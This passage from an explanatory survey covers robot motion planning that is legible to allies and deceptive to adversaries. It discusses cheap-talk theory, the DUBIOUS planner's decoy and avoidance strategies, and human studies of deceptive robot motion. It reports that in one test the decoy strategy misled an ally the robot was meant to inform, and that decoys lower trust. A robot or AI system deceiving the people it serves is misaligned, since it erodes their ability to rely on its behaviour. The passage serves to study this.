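An error about the ally's sensor can be worse. Kulkarni and colleagues show that if the ally has only one possible goal left, it must be the true one, but this holds only because the ally's belief always includes the robot's actual state. If the two labels on the supervisor's display were swapped, she would be wrongly certain that the robot was in the south-west room, and a score that only counts goals would still be 1.

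Kulkarni and colleagues don't plan for uncertain sensors, but a robot could do so cautiously by assuming that the adversary has the most detailed plausible sensor and the ally has the least detailed one. This resembles the two-model test for conformant explanations. Extra detail can only remove goals from an observer's list, so a plan that meets its limits under these assumptions also meets them if the thief's sensor is less detailed or the supervisor's is more detailed. This works only if the possible sensors can be ordered by detail, which isn't true of the two in the hall. It also fails if the thief's best plausible sensor picks up everything that the supervisor's worst one does, because then no plan can leave the thief with more possible goals than the supervisor. Yammanuru and colleagues study a related problem for continuous motion, in which each observer sees only part of a room.

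### One announcement for two audiences

Suppose the robot can only make an announcement that both people hear. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when such a message can be believable.

In their model, the sender knows which of two states is true, and two listeners each choose an action. Let v₁ be what the sender gains in state 1 if the first listener believes the truth instead of the opposite, and w₁ the same for the second listener. The gains in state 2 are v₂ and w₂. A negative value means the sender prefers that listener to be wrong.

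The first listener can believe a private message if v₁ and v₂ are both at least 0, because the sender then has no reason to lie. The same applies to the second listener with w₁ and w₂. Both can believe a public message if

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

For example, suppose the robot is going to one of two rooms. Its owner gains 3 if the supervisor knows the right room and loses 2 if the thief does. If both know, the owner gains 1 whichever room it is, so the owner is better off having the robot tell the truth publicly. The thief would have no reason to believe a private message, but he can believe a public one because the supervisor hears it too. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

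If the loss is 5 when the thief knows the right room, the total is −2 and the owner would rather have the robot lie. The thief can work this out and ignores the announcement. The supervisor hears the same announcement, so she has no reason to believe it either, although she could have trusted a private message. This is called subversion, and Farrell and Gibbons suggest letters of recommendation as another example, since the writer may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

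A public message can also be believable when a private message to either audience would not be. A firm wants its lenders to think profits are high and its union to think they are low, whatever the truth is, so neither would believe a private message. In public, each lie would help the firm with one audience and harm it with the other, so it may be better off telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In the remaining cases, honest talk either works with both listeners, in private and in public, or doesn't work at all.

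Even a believable announcement gives the thief as much information as it gives the supervisor, so it suits a robot only if its owner can tolerate the thief knowing. Movement can reveal the goal to the supervisor and hide it from the thief, because the sensors in the hall show each of them something different. Movement is also harder to fake than talk, since a robot that has to reach the north-east room must actually go there.

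Whether public or private talk is better can depend on whether the listeners affect each other. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, each listener's outcome depends only on their own action, and either kind of talk may be better. *Going Public* (2026) finds that when the listeners decide together, the flexibility of private messages can lose all its value, and the sender then does at least as well in public.

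Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tested some of this theory in a laboratory experiment. Senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts only meaningless talk. Adding a second audience also changed how the sender and the first listener communicated.

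## Motion that allies can read and adversaries cannot

In the hall, the robot could hide its destination from the thief because the thief's sensor missed a distinction that the supervisor's picked up. People watching without sensors often differ in a simpler way, because each sees a different part of the room. The robot can then make its goal obvious in the part the supervisor sees and keep it unclear in the part the thief sees.

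Yammanuru and colleagues turned this into a planning problem. A robot crosses a flat, open area to one of several possible goals. Each observer sees the robot perfectly inside a fixed region and not at all outside it. Each observer also has a motive, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive for allies and negative for adversaries. In capture the flag, for example, teammates would have positive motives and opponents negative ones. The further the number is from 0, the more that observer matters. The score also depends on how early each observer works out the goal, whereas the goal difference that Kulkarni and colleagues use counts only the goals still possible at the end.

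### How the assumed observer guesses

The legibility score is the usual weighted average of the probability that an observer gives to the true goal:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

where T is the length of the trip. For an observer with a limited view, the planner applies the formula only to the part of the path that this observer sees.

The probability comes from Bayes' rule and the assumption that robots move efficiently. Let c be the cost of the path so far, V(now) the lowest cost of reaching goal G from the robot's current position, and V(start) the lowest cost of reaching G from the start. Then

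P(G | path so far) is proportional to P(G) × exp(−c − V(now)) ÷ exp(−V(start))

A goal becomes more likely if the robot's path so far fits into an efficient trip there. The most efficient trip minimizes half the squared speed, added up over the trip, so it follows a straight line at constant speed.

Suppose the laboratory and the archive are equally likely goals, and reaching either from the start has a path cost of 10. After the first stretch, the remaining cost is 8 to the laboratory and 9 to the archive. The laboratory gets a weight of e^(10 − 8) and the archive e^(10 − 9), so the probability of the laboratory is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. The cost so far is the same for both goals and cancels out, so the assumed observer judges the robot only by its current position, regardless of how it got there.

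In *Generating Legible Motion*, an earlier paper that used the same score, Dragan and Srinivasa found that with two goals a program could keep raising legibility by swinging the robot further out. They tested the effect on people by setting different limits on the path's cost. In 297 responses, legibility rose until the limit reached 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and guessed the goal. They were more confident at a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. With very exaggerated paths, more of them believed that the robot was heading for neither goal, the suspicion that M⁰ represents in the Bayesian account of explicability. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore recommend capping the path's cost.

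### Adding up allies and adversaries

The planner looks for the path that maximises

the sum of M × legibility over all allies + the sum of |M| × illegibility over all adversaries

where M is an observer's motive. An early version of the paper measures illegibility in two ways and uses the higher score. The decoy score is the legibility formula with a wrong goal in place of the true one. The ambiguity score is high when the observer considers the true goal about as likely as the others.

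As with the goal difference, the robot can't separate an ally from an adversary who sees and knows the same things. The path then has the same legibility L for both, and if illegibility is simply 1 − L, an ally with weight a and an adversary with weight b contribute

aL + b(1 − L) = b + (a − b)L

The robot should make its goal as clear as possible if a is larger than b, and as unclear as possible if b is larger. To show its goal to the ally while hiding it from the adversary, it needs an area of floor that only one of them can see.

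### DUBIOUS and its two strategies

DUBIOUS, a planner by Yammanuru and colleagues, starts with a straight line to the goal and improves it with STOMP, an existing program that tries random variations of a path and shifts the path towards the better ones. The planner rewards each point on the path that an ally can see, provided the visible path so far indicates the true goal. Points that nobody sees get no reward, so the path tends to bend into the allies' view.

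The designer chooses between two strategies for adversaries. The decoy strategy rewards the robot for making a wrong goal look likely while an adversary is watching. The avoidance strategy penalizes the robot for being in the adversary's view, so it tries to go around the area the adversary can see.

In the early version, DUBIOUS divides the reward at each point by the total weight of the observers who can see it. If only one person can see a point, that person's weight cancels out, so the robot avoids a minor adversary's view as strongly as a major one's. The weights matter only where views overlap, although the objective applies them everywhere.

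The penalty for avoidance is also proportional to the probability of the decoy goal. The penalty should be highest when the adversary is about to identify the true goal, but by then the decoy goal is unlikely, so the penalty is close to zero.

### What the robot gained and lost

The table compares the ally's legibility scores for the straight line and for the paths that DUBIOUS found.

| Observers | Straight line | DUBIOUS | Change |
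|---|---|---|---|
| One ally | 0.440 | 0.452 | +3% |
| Ally and adversary, views partly overlapping | 0.438 | about 0.54 | +23% |
| Ally and adversary, views fully overlapping (case 1) | 0.431 | 0.390 | −10% |
| Ally and adversary, views fully overlapping (case 2) | 0.442 | 0.369 | −17% |

The gain with a single ally is small. The early version reported a larger one, from 0.222 to 0.288, in a test where the ally could see only part of the area. A path planned for someone who sees everything scored just 0.202 there, because it curved away from the other goals and missed the ally's view altogether. On the path from DUBIOUS, the ally could identify the goal after 65% of the trip, compared with 75% on the straight line. (An observer identifies a goal when it is at least five percentage points more likely than any other.)

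The partly overlapping views gave the best result. The ally's score rose by almost a quarter, while the path's legibility to the adversary fell to 0.294 with the decoy strategy and to 0 with avoidance. The robot could do both because it had room to move where only the ally could see it.

When one view fully covered the other, the ally's score fell in both cases, because any movement that misled the adversary in the shared area also misled the ally. In one case, the robot would have done better to ignore its observers and take the straight line. Using the published scores, the overall objective comes to about 0.54 for the decoy path and 0.57 for the straight line. DUBIOUS starts from the straight line, so it must have moved away from a better path, probably because the cost it minimises at each point differs from the overall objective. In the other case, its path scored higher than the straight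 line.

Avoidance also helps little if the adversary can see the goals themselves. The early version tested this with a single adversary. With avoidance, the robot entered the adversary's view as late as possible but then gave its goal away immediately, whereas with a decoy it spent longer in view and turned towards the true goal near the end. The adversary first identified the goal after 82.5% of the trip with both strategies, but the decoy made it more likely to prepare for the wrong goal (a decoy score of 0.164, compared with 0.015 for avoidance).

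Only the early version of the paper includes a test with more than one ally. It has two allies (motives 1 and 0.25) and two adversaries (−0.25 and −1). With avoidance, the main ally could identify the goal halfway through the trip, while the other ally apparently never could. Both allies had legibility scores of about 0.35, close to the 0.33 that an observer would score by considering all three possible goals equally likely throughout. With a decoy, the second ally's score fell to 0.089, so the robot was deceiving an ally it was supposed to inform.

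### Is an unseen robot a hidden one?

The adversary scores 0 under avoidance only because he never saw the robot. He can still guess, and with three equally likely rooms he will be right a third of the time, so a score of 0 does not mean perfect secrecy.

He may do even better, because the robot's absence can also be evidence, as it was in the partly hidden mazes. The observers in DUBIOUS learn only from what they see.

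In the early version's test with the adversary near the goals, the ambiguity score was 0.325 for the straight line and 0.328 for the decoy path, out of a maximum of 0.333. Almost any path counted as well hidden, probably because the robot's time out of sight counted as perfect ambiguity. Since the ambiguity score was higher than the decoy score for every path, the official illegibility score was nearly the same for a deliberately deceptive path as for a straight line to the goal.

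### How well the method would work outside the simulation

The observers in these tests are all simulated. The robot knows exactly what area each one can see and whose side it is on, and neither changes during the trip. If the thief can see slightly further than the robot thinks, a path that skirts the edge of his view may lie entirely inside it. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that the edges of a real observer's view are uncertain, and that adversaries may conceal what they can see or move to get a better look. The test areas also have no obstacles to hide behind.

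The robot's motion depends heavily on hand-chosen settings, including the motives, the strategy and the number of rounds of improvement. More rounds produce more extreme paths, so Yammanuru and colleagues usually stop after 1,000. This limit keeps the robot from swinging out too far, but unlike the cap that Dragan and Srinivasa tested, it isn't based on how people react.

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) compared a decoy path, which points to the wrong goal, with a path that stays ambiguous until the end. Among 313 people who watched part of a path online, the decoy produced significantly more wrong guesses, as the model predicted. In a separate study, 51 people watched six trips and learned the true goal after each one. The decoy fooled everyone the first time, but by the sixth trip it was significantly less effective than the ambiguous path. When there are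 only two goals, observers who notice that the robot always points to the wrong one can work out where it is going.

Decoys may also reduce allies' trust in the robot. When 12 people played a game in which a robot arm pretended to reach for the wrong bottle, their ratings of its trustworthiness fell significantly. Seven thought the deception was intentional, while others found innocent explanations, such as that the arm had to stretch. These players were the robot's opponents, so the study doesn't show how a supervisor would react to a decoy meant for a thief. But she would see the same misleading movement wherever her view overlaps with the thief's, and the planner has no way to tell her that it is meant for the thief.

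Allies may not need to know the robot's destination. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people repeatedly pass a robot in a hallway. People moved more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled where it was going. In a second study with 45 other people, legible motion still helped distracted participants move smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. DUBIOUS assumes that everyone pays full attention whenever the robot is in view. It makes no allowance for peripheral vision, unlike Taylor and colleagues' work with diners.

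Observers who watch repeatedly can learn. In simulations, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that fixed deceptive paths gradually stopped working against an observer who learned (*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*). Observers may also pool what they see, so a robot gains little by staying out of one adversary's view if an accomplice is watching the rest of the room.
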